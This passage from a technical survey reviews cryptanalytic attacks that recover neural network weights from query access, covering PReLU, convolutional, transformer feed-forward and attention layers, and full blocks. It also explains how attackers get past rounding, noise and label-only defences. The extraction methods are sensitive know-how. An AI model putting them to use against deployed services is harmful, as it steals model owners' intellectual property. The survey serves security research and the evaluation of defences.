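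Attacks on activations with kinks are closer to the original attack. PReLU multiplies negative values by a slope s between 0 and 1, which is learned separately for each neuron, so the attacker must also find s. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) recovers the slope and sign together by comparing the neuron's effect on the two sides of its boundary. The effect on the negative side is s times as large as on the positive side, so the smaller effect gives the sign and the ratio gives the slope.

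The attack was tested on five networks with one hidden layer and 31,000 to 47,000 parameters, each trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. With 2.4 to 4.5 million queries, the largest weight error was below 10⁻⁶ in every case. The attack also works when the model returns only its top few probabilities, but not when a layer is wider than the one before. PReLU neurons never switch off completely, so the equations for the following layer always contain more unknown weights than the narrower layer can determine.

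*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends recovery to Leaky ReLU, ELU, HardTanh and step functions. The attacks cover both raw outputs and hard labels. The paper also discusses whether mixing several activations in one network could make it harder to attack.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. The layer is equivalent to an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and the others repeat, so the ReLU attack still applies in principle. But many convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value from each small window of neighbouring outputs. A neuron at its critical point outputs zero, so any positive neighbour in the window hides the crease.

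Max pooling also creates new creases, where two neurons in a window tie for the largest value. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses these ties to recover the kernel. Both neurons apply the same kernel K and bias b to different patches p and q of the picture, so a tie means K·p + b = K·q + b, or K·(p − q) = 0. Enough ties determine K up to a common factor. The bias cancels, so to find it the attacker also needs at least one ordinary critical point that the pooling doesn't hide. At such a point, all the other neurons in the window must have negative inputs, which also reveals the factor's sign.

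The attack used about 166 million queries on a modern version of LeNet-5, a classic network for reading digits. It recovered both convolutional layers completely and 93% of the weights in the first fully connected layer. The largest error in the recovered weights was about 10⁻⁸. The missing weights belong to neurons that are always on or always off. The attack fully recovered a smaller version with a single fully connected hidden layer of 20 neurons.

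These attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, but *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the recovered weights reveal it. In a signature from a convolutional layer, the nonzero entries form a square patch of the image. The patch is the same size as the kernel, and the distance between neighbouring patches gives the stride. Patches cut off at the image's edge show that the network pads its input with zeros, and the number of different kernels gives the number of output channels. Ties between neurons occur only with max pooling, and their spacing gives the size of the pooling window.

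The method identified the architecture of every tested network exactly, from either raw outputs or hard labels, but the tests covered only small networks with two or three convolutional layers. It needed hardly any extra queries, because it analyses vectors the attacker has to measure anyway to recover the weights. In one test, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes, including 17 seconds to work out the architecture. Earlier work had already shown how to identify the architecture of fully connected networks, where the only unknowns are the number and width of the layers.

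## Can the weights inside a transformer be recovered?

Most current language models are transformers. Much of a transformer's computation takes place in its feed-forward layers. In their original form, these layers are networks with one hidden layer, the kind that Hessian methods handle best. In 2026, researchers recovered the weights of feed-forward layers, attention layers and finally a complete transformer block. In each case, they could choose the exact numbers that entered the part under attack, which ordinary users of a language model can't do.

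### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector with d coordinates. A token stands for a word or part of a word in a language model, or a small patch of a picture in a vision transformer. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, and each block has two main parts. Attention lets each token collect information from the others, and the feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to its input through a residual connection. A normalisation step before each part rescales the token vector to a standard size.

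In its original form, the feed-forward layer g(x) is the shallow network from the first section with two differences. Each v_j is now a vector, so the layer has many outputs, and a constant vector is added at the end. The layer's width m is typically a few times d, which rules out the two-Hessian method.

### Sixteen Hessians from one input

Hasan and Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attack one such layer directly. They choose the vector x that enters the layer after normalisation, and they see the layer's complete output, g(x). The residual connection doesn't prevent the attack. An attacker who sees x + g(x) can subtract x, and even without the subtraction the Hessian would be the same, because the second derivatives of x are zero.

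The targets were six small vision transformers trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, each with four blocks, d = 64 and m = 128. Three used GELU and three used SiLU, and each classified 78% to 80% of the test images correctly. The attacker uses the Hessians of T = 16 randomly weighted sums of the outputs, all obtained from 8,193 queries around a single input.

Sixteen Hessians can't span the 128-dimensional space that the searches in earlier sections need. Hasan and Vassilev therefore use joint factorisation, which fits all the Hessians at once:

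H_t ≈ Σ a_tj u_j u_jᵀ, for t = 1, …, T.

Every Hessian shares the same unit vectors u_j but has its own coefficients a_tj. Starting from random directions, an optimiser adjusts all the directions and coefficients together to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The attacker runs this from three random starts and keeps the result that best fits the Hessians.

Counting unknowns shows how many Hessians this needs at the very least. A unit vector has d − 1 free numbers, and each neuron has one coefficient per Hessian, so there are m(d − 1) + Tm unknowns. T Hessians provide T·d(d + 1)/2 equations. Requiring at least as many equations as unknowns gives

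T ≥ m(d − 1) / (d(d + 1)/2 − m),

as long as the denominator is positive. For d = 64 and m = 128, the right side is 8,064/1,952, or 4.13, so at least five Hessians are necessary. For d = 768 and m = 3,072, it is 8.06, so at least nine are. When m = d, the bound is exactly 2, in agreement with the two-Hessian method. In large layers it is close to 2m/d, so a bigger layer with the same proportions needs hardly any more Hessians, although each one takes more queries to measure.

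Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique or stable solution. Hasan and Vassilev tested several values of T using the same 8,193 queries. They matched each true direction with a recovered one and averaged the absolute cosines between them. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated random directions would score roughly 0.3.

| T | GELU: mean cosine | GELU: share at 0.90 or above | GELU: condition number | SiLU: mean cosine | SiLU: share at 0.90 or above | SiLU: condition number |
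|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0% | no unique solution | 0.52 | 0% | no unique solution |
| 8 | 0.84 | 66% | 90 | 0.75 | 36% | 196 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 87% | 26 | 0.94 | 92% | 45 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 88% | 16 | 0.96 | 95% | 23 |

The cosines come from one model per activation, and the condition numbers are averages over three.

With T = 4, there are 8,576 unknowns but only 8,320 equations. The optimiser could fit the Hessians closely with the wrong directions, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the attack worked.

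With T = 8, the solution was locally unique in all six models, so any small change to the directions and coefficients would alter the Hessians. The condition number is the ratio between the largest and smallest effects that equally large changes can have on the Hessians. At a condition number of 196, an error in the combination of unknowns that affects the Hessians least changes them 196 times less than an equally large error in the combination that affects them most, so an optimiser can easily miss it. Going from 8 to 16 Hessians reduced the condition number by a factor of three to four, and most directions became recoverable.

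At T = 16, the mean cosine across the three models was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. Results varied little when Hasan and Vassilev changed the random choices in the attack. When they attacked the feed-forward layer of every block in one GELU model, the mean cosines ranged from 0.89 to 0.94.

### How much the recovered directions are worth

The table counts a neuron's direction as recovered even at a cosine of 0.90, which is 26 degrees from the true direction. Fiedler and colleagues accepted errors of only about 3 degrees in their tests on deep tanh networks, and the best attacks on small ReLU networks recover weights to nine or more decimal places. The NIST attack finds the approximate directions of most neurons, but this is far from recovering the weights.

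Most of the remaining error seems to come from the optimiser, not the measurements. When Hasan and Vassilev gave the optimiser exact Hessians for a GELU model, the mean cosine rose only from 0.920 to 0.934. Starting the optimiser from directions found one at a time, instead of random ones, also led to 0.934.

This may help explain why the recovered directions are more accurate for SiLU than for GELU at T = 16 and T = 32, even though SiLU has a worse condition number at every T. Hasan and Vassilev say that SiLU's weaker conditioning is consistent with its slightly lower recovery, but in their results its recovery is lower only at T = 4 and T = 8. The condition number mainly describes how measurement errors affect the solution, so it needn't predict which activation does better if those errors are no longer the main problem.

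In the second part of the study, Hasan and Vassilev built a substitute for the layer. They kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted the lengths, signs, biases and output weights to the layer's outputs on 12,000 further inputs. These inputs were vectors that reach the layer when the model processes real pictures, so the attacker needs access to those vectors as well. They then put the substitute into the original classifier and left everything else unchanged.

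| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Same predicted class as the original | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| Loss of test accuracy, in percentage points | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Correlation between matched hidden neurons | 0.71 | 0.81 |

It isn't clear how much the recovered directions contributed to this, because Hasan and Vassilev don't report training a substitute without them. Ordinary training on the same 12,000 answers might have produced an equally good substitute, since the answers contain 768,000 numbers and the whole layer has only 16,576 parameters. Hasan and Vassilev also don't report how often the classifier would give the same answer with the layer removed. Some of the agreement would probably remain, because the residual connection carries each token past the layer and the other three blocks are the originals.

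### Gated layers mix two directions per neuron

Many recent language models use a different kind of feed-forward layer, which Hasan and Vassilev left for future work. In a gated layer, each neuron computes a product,

φ(w·x)(u·x),

and multiplies it by an output weight vector v. The gate vector w controls how much of the linear signal u·x gets through. The layer is called SwiGLU if φ is SiLU and GeGLU if φ is GELU. The versions in language models often have no biases.

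By the product rule, the gradient of one neuron is φ'(w·x)(u·x) w + φ(w·x) u. Differentiating again gives its Hessian:

φ''(w·x)(u·x) w wᵀ + φ'(w·x)(w uᵀ + u wᵀ).

There is no u uᵀ term, because u·x is linear. The second term mixes the two vectors and usually has rank two. For example, with w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the neuron computes φ(x₁)x₂, and its Hessian has rows (φ''(x₁)x₂, φ'(x₁)) and (φ'(x₁), 0). The determinant is −φ'(x₁)², so the matrix has rank two unless φ'(x₁) is zero.

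Each neuron therefore adds two dimensions to the space of Hessians instead of one. Within them, the only rank-one matrices are multiples of w wᵀ, because adding any of the mixed term makes the determinant negative. An attacker can still search the space for rank-one matrices, which should give the gate directions.

Shi and Fu (2026) used this search in an attack described in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*. They don't prove that combining several neurons never produces another rank-one matrix, but the earlier counting argument suggests that this is unlikely in layers of normal proportions. Each neuron contributes two dimensions, so the limit for d inputs is about d²/4 neurons, or about 9,200 for 192 inputs. The Qwen3-0.6B language model has 3,072 neurons per feed-forward layer, so the attack can start with 192 of the layer's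 1,024 input coordinates and set the others to zero.

**Signs.** To find the signs and lengths, Shi and Fu query each input x together with −x. SiLU is the sum of an odd function, z/2, and an even one, (z/2) tanh(z/2). The linear factor u·x changes sign with x, so the two parts separate:

- Half the sum of the two outputs is Σ ½(w·x)(u·x) v.
- Half their difference is Σ ½(w·x) tanh(w·x/2)(u·x) v.

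For one neuron with w·x = 2, u·x = 3 and v = 1, the outputs are 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 2.28. Replacing w with −w changes half the sum to −3 but leaves half the difference unchanged. An attacker can therefore fit everything except the signs using the differences, then find the signs by solving linear equations based on the sums.

In an ungated SiLU layer, each output provides only d + 1 coefficients for finding the signs. In a gated layer, the sums are quadratic in x, so each output provides about d²/2 coefficients. Gating therefore makes the signs easier to recover, although it complicates the Hessian.

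Let ℓ be the length of the gate vector. When x is small, tanh(w·x/2) is close to w·x/2, and the neuron's contribution to the difference is proportional to ℓ². When x is large, the tanh is close to 1 or −1, and the contribution is proportional to ℓ. Dividing the first contribution by the second gives the length. Only the product of u and v can be determined, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the layer unchanged.

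Shi and Fu tested the method on layers from language models with public weights, which let them check the results. In the tests below, the layers computed and returned their outputs at 64-bit precision.

| Model | Part of the layer recovered | Neurons | Median relative error of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | all 1,024 inputs, 128 outputs | 3,072 | 4·10⁻⁸ to 9·10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 inputs, 128 outputs | 8,192 | 0.2% |
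| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | all 1,152 inputs and outputs | 6,912 | 0.5% |

In the Llama test, every recovered gate direction was within one degree of the true one, with a cosine of at least 0.99993. For Qwen, 84% to 97% of the recovered entries were within one rounding step of the published 16-bit weights. When the target layers ran at lower precision, as deployed models usually do, the median output error was 0.3% to 4.6%.

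These results are much more accurate than the NIST ones, even though the layers are larger. Shi and Fu measured Hessians at 64 inputs for 128 outputs each, giving 8,192 Hessians, more than the 6,144 dimensions they needed to span for Qwen. They also used 64-bit outputs and repeatedly refined the weights against new queries. This took up to 28 million queries per Qwen layer, for a part with about 6.7 million weights. Measuring full Hessians over all 1,024 coordinates would have taken 268 million queries, so after the first 192 coordinates they measured only the product of each Hessian with a few chosen vectors.

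### Recovering attention with designed sequences

In its simplest version, an attention head outputs a single number and has a d-by-d score matrix S and a value vector p. It compares the last token of a sequence, x_N, with every token x_i by computing the score x_iᵀS x_N. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the numbers p·x_i.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, recover one head exactly with d + d² queries. A sequence with a single token always gives that token a weight of 1, so the output is p·x, and d such queries reveal p. The other queries have two tokens, q + z and q. Their scores differ by zᵀSq, so the output is

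p·q + s(zᵀSq)(p·z),

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Everything here is known except zᵀSq, and the attacker finds it by inverting the sigmoid.

For example, let p = (2, 1), z = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), and suppose the output is 2.245. Subtracting p·q = 1 and dividing by p·z = 2 gives 0.622. The sigmoid equals 0.622 at 0.5, so the entry of S in row 1 and column 2 is 0.5. Each such query gives one linear equation for the entries of S. In practice S is the product of two narrow matrices. No query can separate the two matrices, but S has low rank, so fewer queries are needed to recover it. If the rank is r, a number proportional to rd is enough.

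With several heads, the output is a sum of such terms and the attacker can't simply invert it. Heads that share the same score matrix are also impossible to tell apart, because only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest by repeating tokens. They send one token q + z followed by n copies of q. Compared with sending q alone, each head changes the output by

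c r/(n + r), where r = exp(zᵀSq) and c = p·z.

This formula holds because the first token shares each head's attention with n identical tokens, so its weight is r/(n + r). The total is a sum of simple fractions in n, and measuring it at 2H values of n determines r and c for all H heads. For example, if one head has r = 1 and c = 1 and another has r = 2 and c = 3, the output changes by 2.5, 1.83, 1.45 and 1.2 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and only these two heads fit all four numbers. Both this method and Fefferman's proof for tanh networks identify weights from the places where a function becomes infinite.

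The result for each pair of vectors z and q is a list of heads in unknown order. To match the lists, Kim and Kim also query the sums of two vectors. The number zᵀSq for z₁ + z₂ must equal the sum of the numbers for z₁ and z₂, and for randomly chosen vectors this works only if all three belong to the same head. The method uses 2d² − 1 pairs of vectors with 2H queries each, plus one query for a single token, which makes

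2H(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1.

For d = 64 and eight heads, that is 131,057 queries for 33,280 unknown numbers. No sequence is longer than 2H + 1 tokens.

The method's main weakness is that it needs very precise outputs. Sums of fractions with different values of r can be almost equal, so small errors in the outputs become large errors in the recovered heads. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in every test. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, the attack succeeded in 99 of 100 tests with three coordinates and two heads, in one of 100 with four heads, and in none with eight.

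These attacks don't use Hessians, but attention has the same kind of curvature as a gated layer. As a function of z, the two-token output is a sum of terms s(w·z)(p·z) plus a constant, where w = Sq. Each term is a gated neuron with a sigmoid gate, and its Hessian contains w wᵀ and w pᵀ + p wᵀ. Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that such Hessians could reveal several heads if each head has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, but they note that small errors in the Hessians could make the method fail.

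Sarangi and colleagues study how many inputs are needed to determine an attention layer at all. They show that an attacker who varies the number of tokens can identify the layer's function with a number of inputs proportional to d times the number of heads, whereas their general argument for smooth networks requires on the order of d².

### From separate parts to a complete block

All the attacks so far have direct access to one part of the block. An attacker who controls only the block's input has to get past the normalisation step first. If N(x) is the normalised vector and g is one output of the feed-forward layer, the chain rule gives

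∇²[g(N(x))] = Jᵀ (∇²g) J + Σ (∂g/∂z_r) ∇²N_r(x),

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of N and z_r is the r-th coordinate of the normalised vector. The first term contains distorted versions Jᵀw_j of the weight vectors. The second is curvature from the normalisation itself, and it would be there even if the feed-forward layer were linear. Suppose the normalisation rescales a two-coordinate vector to length √2. The first normalised coordinate is then √2 x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), whose second derivative along x₁ at (1, 1) is −0.75. Hasan and Vassilev point out this problem and avoid it by sending their queries after the normalisation.

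*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes an attack that recovers a complete block with two normalisation steps, several attention heads, residual connections and a ReLU or SwiGLU feed-forward layer. The attacker sends sequences of arbitrary vectors and sees only the block's output for the last token.

**The combined attention matrix.** The attacker sends sequences that end in a zero vector. This makes all attention scores zero, so every head gives every token the same weight. The attention output is then the average of the normalised tokens multiplied by a single matrix M, the sum of all the heads' value matrices. Sending more copies of the same nonzero token, in a sequence of fixed length, increases the length of this output without changing its direction. Normalisation makes Hessians harder to interpret,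 but it helps the attacker here by removing nearly all of the change in length, so the feed-forward layer receives almost the same input each time. The residual connection carries the full change to the block's output, so the attacker can see how M acts on the chosen token.

**The feed-forward layer.** With only one token in the sequence, the attention output depends on M but not on the scores, so an attacker who knows M can calculate the feed-forward layer's exact input. Subtracting the residual from the block's output gives the layer's output. For ReLU layers, Zheng and colleagues train a network twice as wide on these input-output pairs, merge neurons that switch at the same boundary, and keep the m most important ones. They chose their method, which resembles Expand-and-Cluster, over the usual search for critical points because 16-bit arithmetic rounds away the tiny steps used in that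 search.

Once the attacker knows the feed-forward layer, they recover the individual attention heads and then adjust all the weights together to match the complete block.

The largest test blocks had d = 256, eight heads, 1,024 feed-forward neurons and up to 1.05 million parameters. The attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter, which is possible because each answer contains 256 numbers. On new inputs, the relative error of the recovered block was at most 2·10⁻¹⁵ when the target used 64-bit arithmetic, 5·10⁻⁷ with 32 bits, and 0.8% with BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The attack therefore tolerates low precision much better than Kim and Kim's method.

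Zheng and colleagues tested their attack on synthetic blocks, so their results don't show how it performs on trained weights. The blocks also had no positional encoding, the signal that represents token order. Trained models stack dozens of blocks, and the attacker sees only the output of the last one. According to Zheng and colleagues, Lin and colleagues extended recovery to several layers in November 2026, including a known positional encoding. Their attack uses the final vectors of all tokens, and they tested it on small synthetic models in 128-bit arithmetic.

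A normal interface also protects a language model because users send text, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. An attacker therefore can't send a zero vector or move one coordinate by 0.01. Shi and Fu describe working out a single layer's responses from the model's final outputs as an unsolved problem. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that the access they assume could arise in split inference, where different machines run different parts of a model and pass the intermediate vectors between them.

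## Do rounding, noise or label-only answers prevent recovery?

Most of the attacks described so far rely on raw outputs with many correct digits. A service can instead return probabilities, round its answers, add noise or return only the predicted class. Each measure makes recovery harder, but researchers have found attacks that recover weights from at least some small networks despite each one.

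### Full probabilities

As noted earlier, the probabilities p_i that a service returns determine the differences between the raw outputs y_i:

log p_i − log p_j = y_i − y_j.

In the example from the first section, the raw outputs 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog give probabilities of 0.6381 and 0.2347. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.0002, and the true difference between the raw outputs is 1. If the network has a single output y and the service returns q, the sigmoid of y, the attacker can compute y itself as log(q/(1 − q)).

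Rounding can hurt recovery more when the model returns probabilities than when it returns raw outputs. An error of τ in a probability p changes log p by about τ/p. When probabilities are rounded to four decimals, the logarithm of the cat probability is off by at most 0.00008, but for a class with a probability of 0.001 the error can reach 0.05. An attacker therefore does best near inputs where at least two classes are fairly likely.

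### The top few probabilities

In their attack on PReLU networks, Chen and colleagues use these differences, y_j − y_1, in place of the raw outputs. Subtracting the first output neuron's weights and bias from those of every output neuron gives a network whose raw outputs are these differences. The attack recovers this adjusted network, which has the same hidden layers as the original and gives the same probabilities.

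The binary search for critical points compares the difference between the same two classes at both ends of a line, but a service that returns only the top few probabilities may not include both classes at each end. For example, if the top two classes are cat and dog at one end and fox and owl at the other, the answers have no classes in common. The attack then moves the two inputs towards each other until their answers share at least two classes.

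Chen and colleagues tested this on three networks with ten classes, the first two trained on random data and the third on MNIST. Each cell below gives the number of queries and the largest weight error.

| Network | All ten probabilities | Top three | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-16-10 | 24 million; 2·10⁻¹¹ | 32 million; 1·10⁻⁶ | 33 million; 1·10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20-10-10 | 7.9 million; 1·10⁻¹¹ | 8.5 million; 4·10⁻¹¹ | failed |
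| 784-10-10 | 0.9 million; 2·10⁻⁵ | 1.4 million; 8·10⁻⁶ | 2.5 million; 6·10⁻⁵ |

Withholding most of the probabilities hardly affected the attack, except on the 20-10-10 network. There, the attack couldn't reach some critical points when given only the top two probabilities, and it got stuck while looking for points from which to compute the slopes. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to that particular network but don't know in general which networks cause it. All three networks were very small, with at most 16 hidden neurons.

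Hessian methods lose more, because each set of queries yields only one Hessian per independent difference. With 64 inputs and the top five probabilities, a set of 8,193 queries gives four Hessians, provided the same five classes stay on top throughout. Collecting 16 Hessians would then take four sets instead of one, or about 33,000 queries.

### Rounding and noise

Hasan and Vassilev tested whether small output errors stop their attack on transformer feed-forward layers. They either rounded every output of one GELU model to four decimals or added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴. The table gives the mean cosine between true and recovered directions for different finite-difference steps.

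| Step h | Rounding to four decimals | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.326 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| 0.10 | 0.690 | 0.403 |
| 0.20 | 0.914 | 0.751 |
| 0.30 | 0.919 | 0.908 |

At a step of 0.01, which works well for exact outputs, the attack recovered practically nothing. By a rough estimate, purely random directions would score about 0.32. This is higher than the average absolute cosine of about 0.10 between two random directions in 64 dimensions, because the score pairs 128 recovered directions with 128 true ones in the most favourable way.

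At a step of 0.30, the attack did almost as well as it did without rounding, where it scored 0.920. A longer step reduces the effect of output errors such as rounding but increases truncation error. When outputs are rounded to four decimals and the step is 0.01, the diagonal formula divides a multiple of 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁴, so its estimate for each output can only be a whole number. At a step of 0.30, the possible estimates are 0.0011 apart. The truncation error is 900 times larger, but it was small at the shorter step.

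Noise required longer steps than rounding because its errors were larger. Rounding to four decimals causes errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9·10⁻⁵, and the added noise was roughly 3.5 times larger. Since the effect of output errors scales with 1/h², where h is the step length, a step about 1.9 times longer offsets the difference. The table fits that estimate, with noise at a step of 0.20 giving about the same score as rounding at 0.10.

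An attacker can choose the step without knowing the true weights. Hasan and Vassilev suggest trying several and keeping the one where the recovered directions best fit the Hessians. Trying all five steps in the table would take 40,965 queries. The test used one model and one random seed, so the scores may vary, but the improvement from 0.33 to more than 0.90 is far larger than the variation between seeds in their other experiments.

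### Would stronger rounding or noise work?

Rounding to three decimals instead of four could defeat this attack, because it makes the output errors ten times larger. At a step of 0.30, the amplified errors would be about as large as those with four decimals at a step of 0.095, where the score was roughly 0.69. The attacker could compensate by increasing the step to about 0.95, but nobody has shown that the truncation error would still be tolerable.

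An attacker can also get around rounding if the service accepts inputs with many digits. Suppose an output rounded to two decimals changes from 0.66 to 0.67 somewhere along a line. The exact output at that point is 0.665, and a binary search of about 50 queries can locate the point very precisely. The attacker then has an input whose output they know almost exactly. Rounding alone therefore limits the information in each answer but doesn't permanently hide the exact function. Noise, or inputs restricted to a coarse grid such as 8-bit pixels, would interfere with this search.

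How much rounding affects honest users depends on what they use the outputs for. Rounding raw outputs to one decimal changes the difference between any two by at most 0.1, which changes the ratio of their probabilities by at most about 11%. Users who only want the most likely class would notice this only when the top two are almost tied. Rounding probabilities to two decimals is worse for users interested in rare outcomes, because 0.004 and 0.00001 both become zero. Hasan and Vassilev recommend judging such defences together with their effect on legitimate outputs, but their own test doesn't measure that effect.

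If the service draws fresh noise for every answer, the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. Averaging N answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √N, so 12 repetitions would reduce the noise in the test to the level of the rounding errors, while raising the total number of queries from 8,193 to about 98,000. But if the attacker chooses the best step each time, the error in the Hessian is proportional to the square root of the output error, so making the Hessian error ten times smaller takes about 10,000 repetitions of each query.

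A service can prevent this by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that repeating a query returns the same answer and reveals nothing new. The attacker can still query many slightly different inputs and fit a smooth curve through the answers, which averages out the noise if it varies independently between neighbouring inputs. Noise that stays constant across a neighbourhood does not help the service either, because finite differences cancel it.

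### How labels reveal ReLU weights

An attacker who sees only labels can still find where the label changes. Let g be the difference between the raw outputs of the two leading classes. The label changes at inputs where g(x) = 0, which form the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, g is piecewise linear, so the decision boundary is made of flat pieces that meet where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues call an input where these pieces meet a dual point, because it is both on the decision boundary and a critical point of a neuron.

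To find a bend in the decision boundary, the attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels. A binary search of 50 queries locates the boundary between them to within 10⁻¹⁵ times their distance apart. The attacker then moves along that flat piece of the boundary until the boundary turns away. On each side of the bend, they measure the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the flat piece. They do this by taking a small step along one coordinate and searching for the change in another coordinate that leads back to the boundary.

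Each normal is parallel to the gradient of g on its side of the bend, but labels don't determine the gradient's length. When the neuron switches, the gradient changes by a multiple of the weight vector w, so w lies in the plane spanned by the two normals. One dual point isn't enough to find the direction of w within that plane, but a second dual point of the same neuron, in a region where a different set of other neurons is on, usually gives a different plane, and the two planes intersect along the direction of w.

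Take a network with three inputs where, in the region of interest,

g(x) = x₃ + max(x₁, 0) − max(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, 0).

The inputs (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) are both dual points of the last neuron, which has w = (1, 2, 0). The normals are parallel to (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −2, 1) at the first point, and to (1, 0, 1) and (0, −2, 1) at the second. The first pair spans the plane of vectors whose second coordinate is twice the first. The only such vectors in the plane spanned by the second pair are multiples of (1, 2, 0), which is the neuron's weight vector up to a common factor. Since the neuron switches at (−1, 1, 0), its bias is −1 on the same scale.

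Recovering a neuron's signature takes many more queries when the model returns only labels. With 64 inputs, it requires two normals, which take 2 × 63 searches at 50 queries each, or about 6,300 queries. With raw outputs, it takes about 256 queries at a single critical point.

**Signs.** With raw outputs, an attacker can find which side of its boundary a neuron is on by comparing how fast the output changes on each side. With only labels, Carlini and colleagues compare distances instead. On the side where the neuron is on, it passes changes in the input to later layers, so later neurons tend to reach their switching points sooner. The next bend in the decision boundary is therefore usually closer on that side. The effect is modest, with later neurons changing about 1.2 times faster on average, so the attack takes a majority vote over many dual points. If only 55% of the comparisons are correct,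 the vote needs about 1,000 of them for 99% confidence.

### From four neurons to 832

The first hard-label attack handled only tiny networks. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considered ReLU networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether the output is positive. Its attack measures the linear function the network computes for different combinations of active neurons. If the network has n neurons, n + 1 well-chosen combinations determine all its weights, up to a common positive factor in the output.

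The attack has to guess which neurons are active in each case, so for n neurons spread over k hidden layers, its computing time is proportional to n·2^(n² + n + k). With two hidden layers, the formula gives about 17 million for four neurons and 10²³ for eight. Chen and colleagues attacked networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but according to Carlini and colleagues, none had more than four hidden neurons. Nearly all of those parameters must therefore have come from very large inputs.

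Later in 2024, Carlini and colleagues presented the method based on dual points and argued that the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, four hidden layers, 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They recovered most neurons' signatures to 18 or more bits, a relative error of about 4·10⁻⁶, and found the correct sign of every hidden neuron. Thirteen neurons in the second and third layers needed a second round of voting.

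This was a test of the individual steps, not a complete attack through the label interface:

- The researchers computed the boundary's normals from the network's own gradients instead of searching for them with queries.
- They left out the step that groups dual points by neuron. It would have compared about a million points with one another, which they estimated would take weeks.
- For the sign tests, they supplied the dual points and normals in advance.
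- When attacking each layer, they assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers.

With these shortcuts, recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core computer.

### Neurons that almost never switch

The claim that hard-label extraction is polynomial assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron that matters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this assumption for deep networks. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing, then measured how often each neuron switched on or off between random inputs. The lowest switching rates in each layer fell exponentially with depth.

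They also collected a million dual points and found that a neuron's share of them was proportional to its probability of switching, 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is on. A neuron that is off for one input in a million has a switching probability of 2·10⁻⁶. The attack needs at least two dual points per neuron, and the number of queries needed to find them for such neurons can grow exponentially with depth.

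Leaving out a neuron that is almost always off does little harm, because it contributes nothing to the output for nearly all inputs. But a neuron that is almost always on does affect the output, and if the attacker leaves it out, every equation for the next layer lacks a term. Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more dual points reduced the error at first, but then it levelled off. The error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width.

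**The way round.** A neuron that is always on never uses the flat part of its ReLU, so it computes an ordinary linear function, p = w·z + b, where z holds the outputs of the previous layer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(2a + 3p − 1, 0), where a comes from an ordinary neuron. Substituting for p gives

max(2a + 3w·z + 3b − 1, 0).

The attacker can therefore treat a and z as inputs to the next-layer neuron. Recovering that neuron's weights gives 2 for a and 3w for z, up to a common factor. This reveals the direction of w even though the hidden neuron never switched.

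If several neurons in a layer are always on, the next layer reveals only sums of their weight vectors. Different next-layer neurons give different sums, and together the sums determine the space the weight vectors span. Any set of vectors that spans the same space can replace the originals, as long as the copy has no ReLU at those neurons. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 such neurons, the largest angle between the true and recovered spaces was about 10⁻⁸.

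The copy can be wrong when one of these neurons switches. If the attacker treats 20 neurons as fixed, and each leaves its usual state on at most one input in a million, the copy is correct on at least 99.998% of inputs. This bound holds only for the input distribution used in the attack, so a neuron that never switches on random inputs might still switch on real pictures.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other on the networks they tested. Carlini and colleagues tested four hidden layers and already needed many extra dual points for neurons that were almost always off, while the exponential growth appears over 20 layers. Ito and colleagues expect attacks on raw outputs to have the same problem, since those also need a neuron to switch before they can measure it. They also assume dual points are free of measurement error, and they describe both their attack and the original as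 entirely theoretical.

### Fewer steps with internal access

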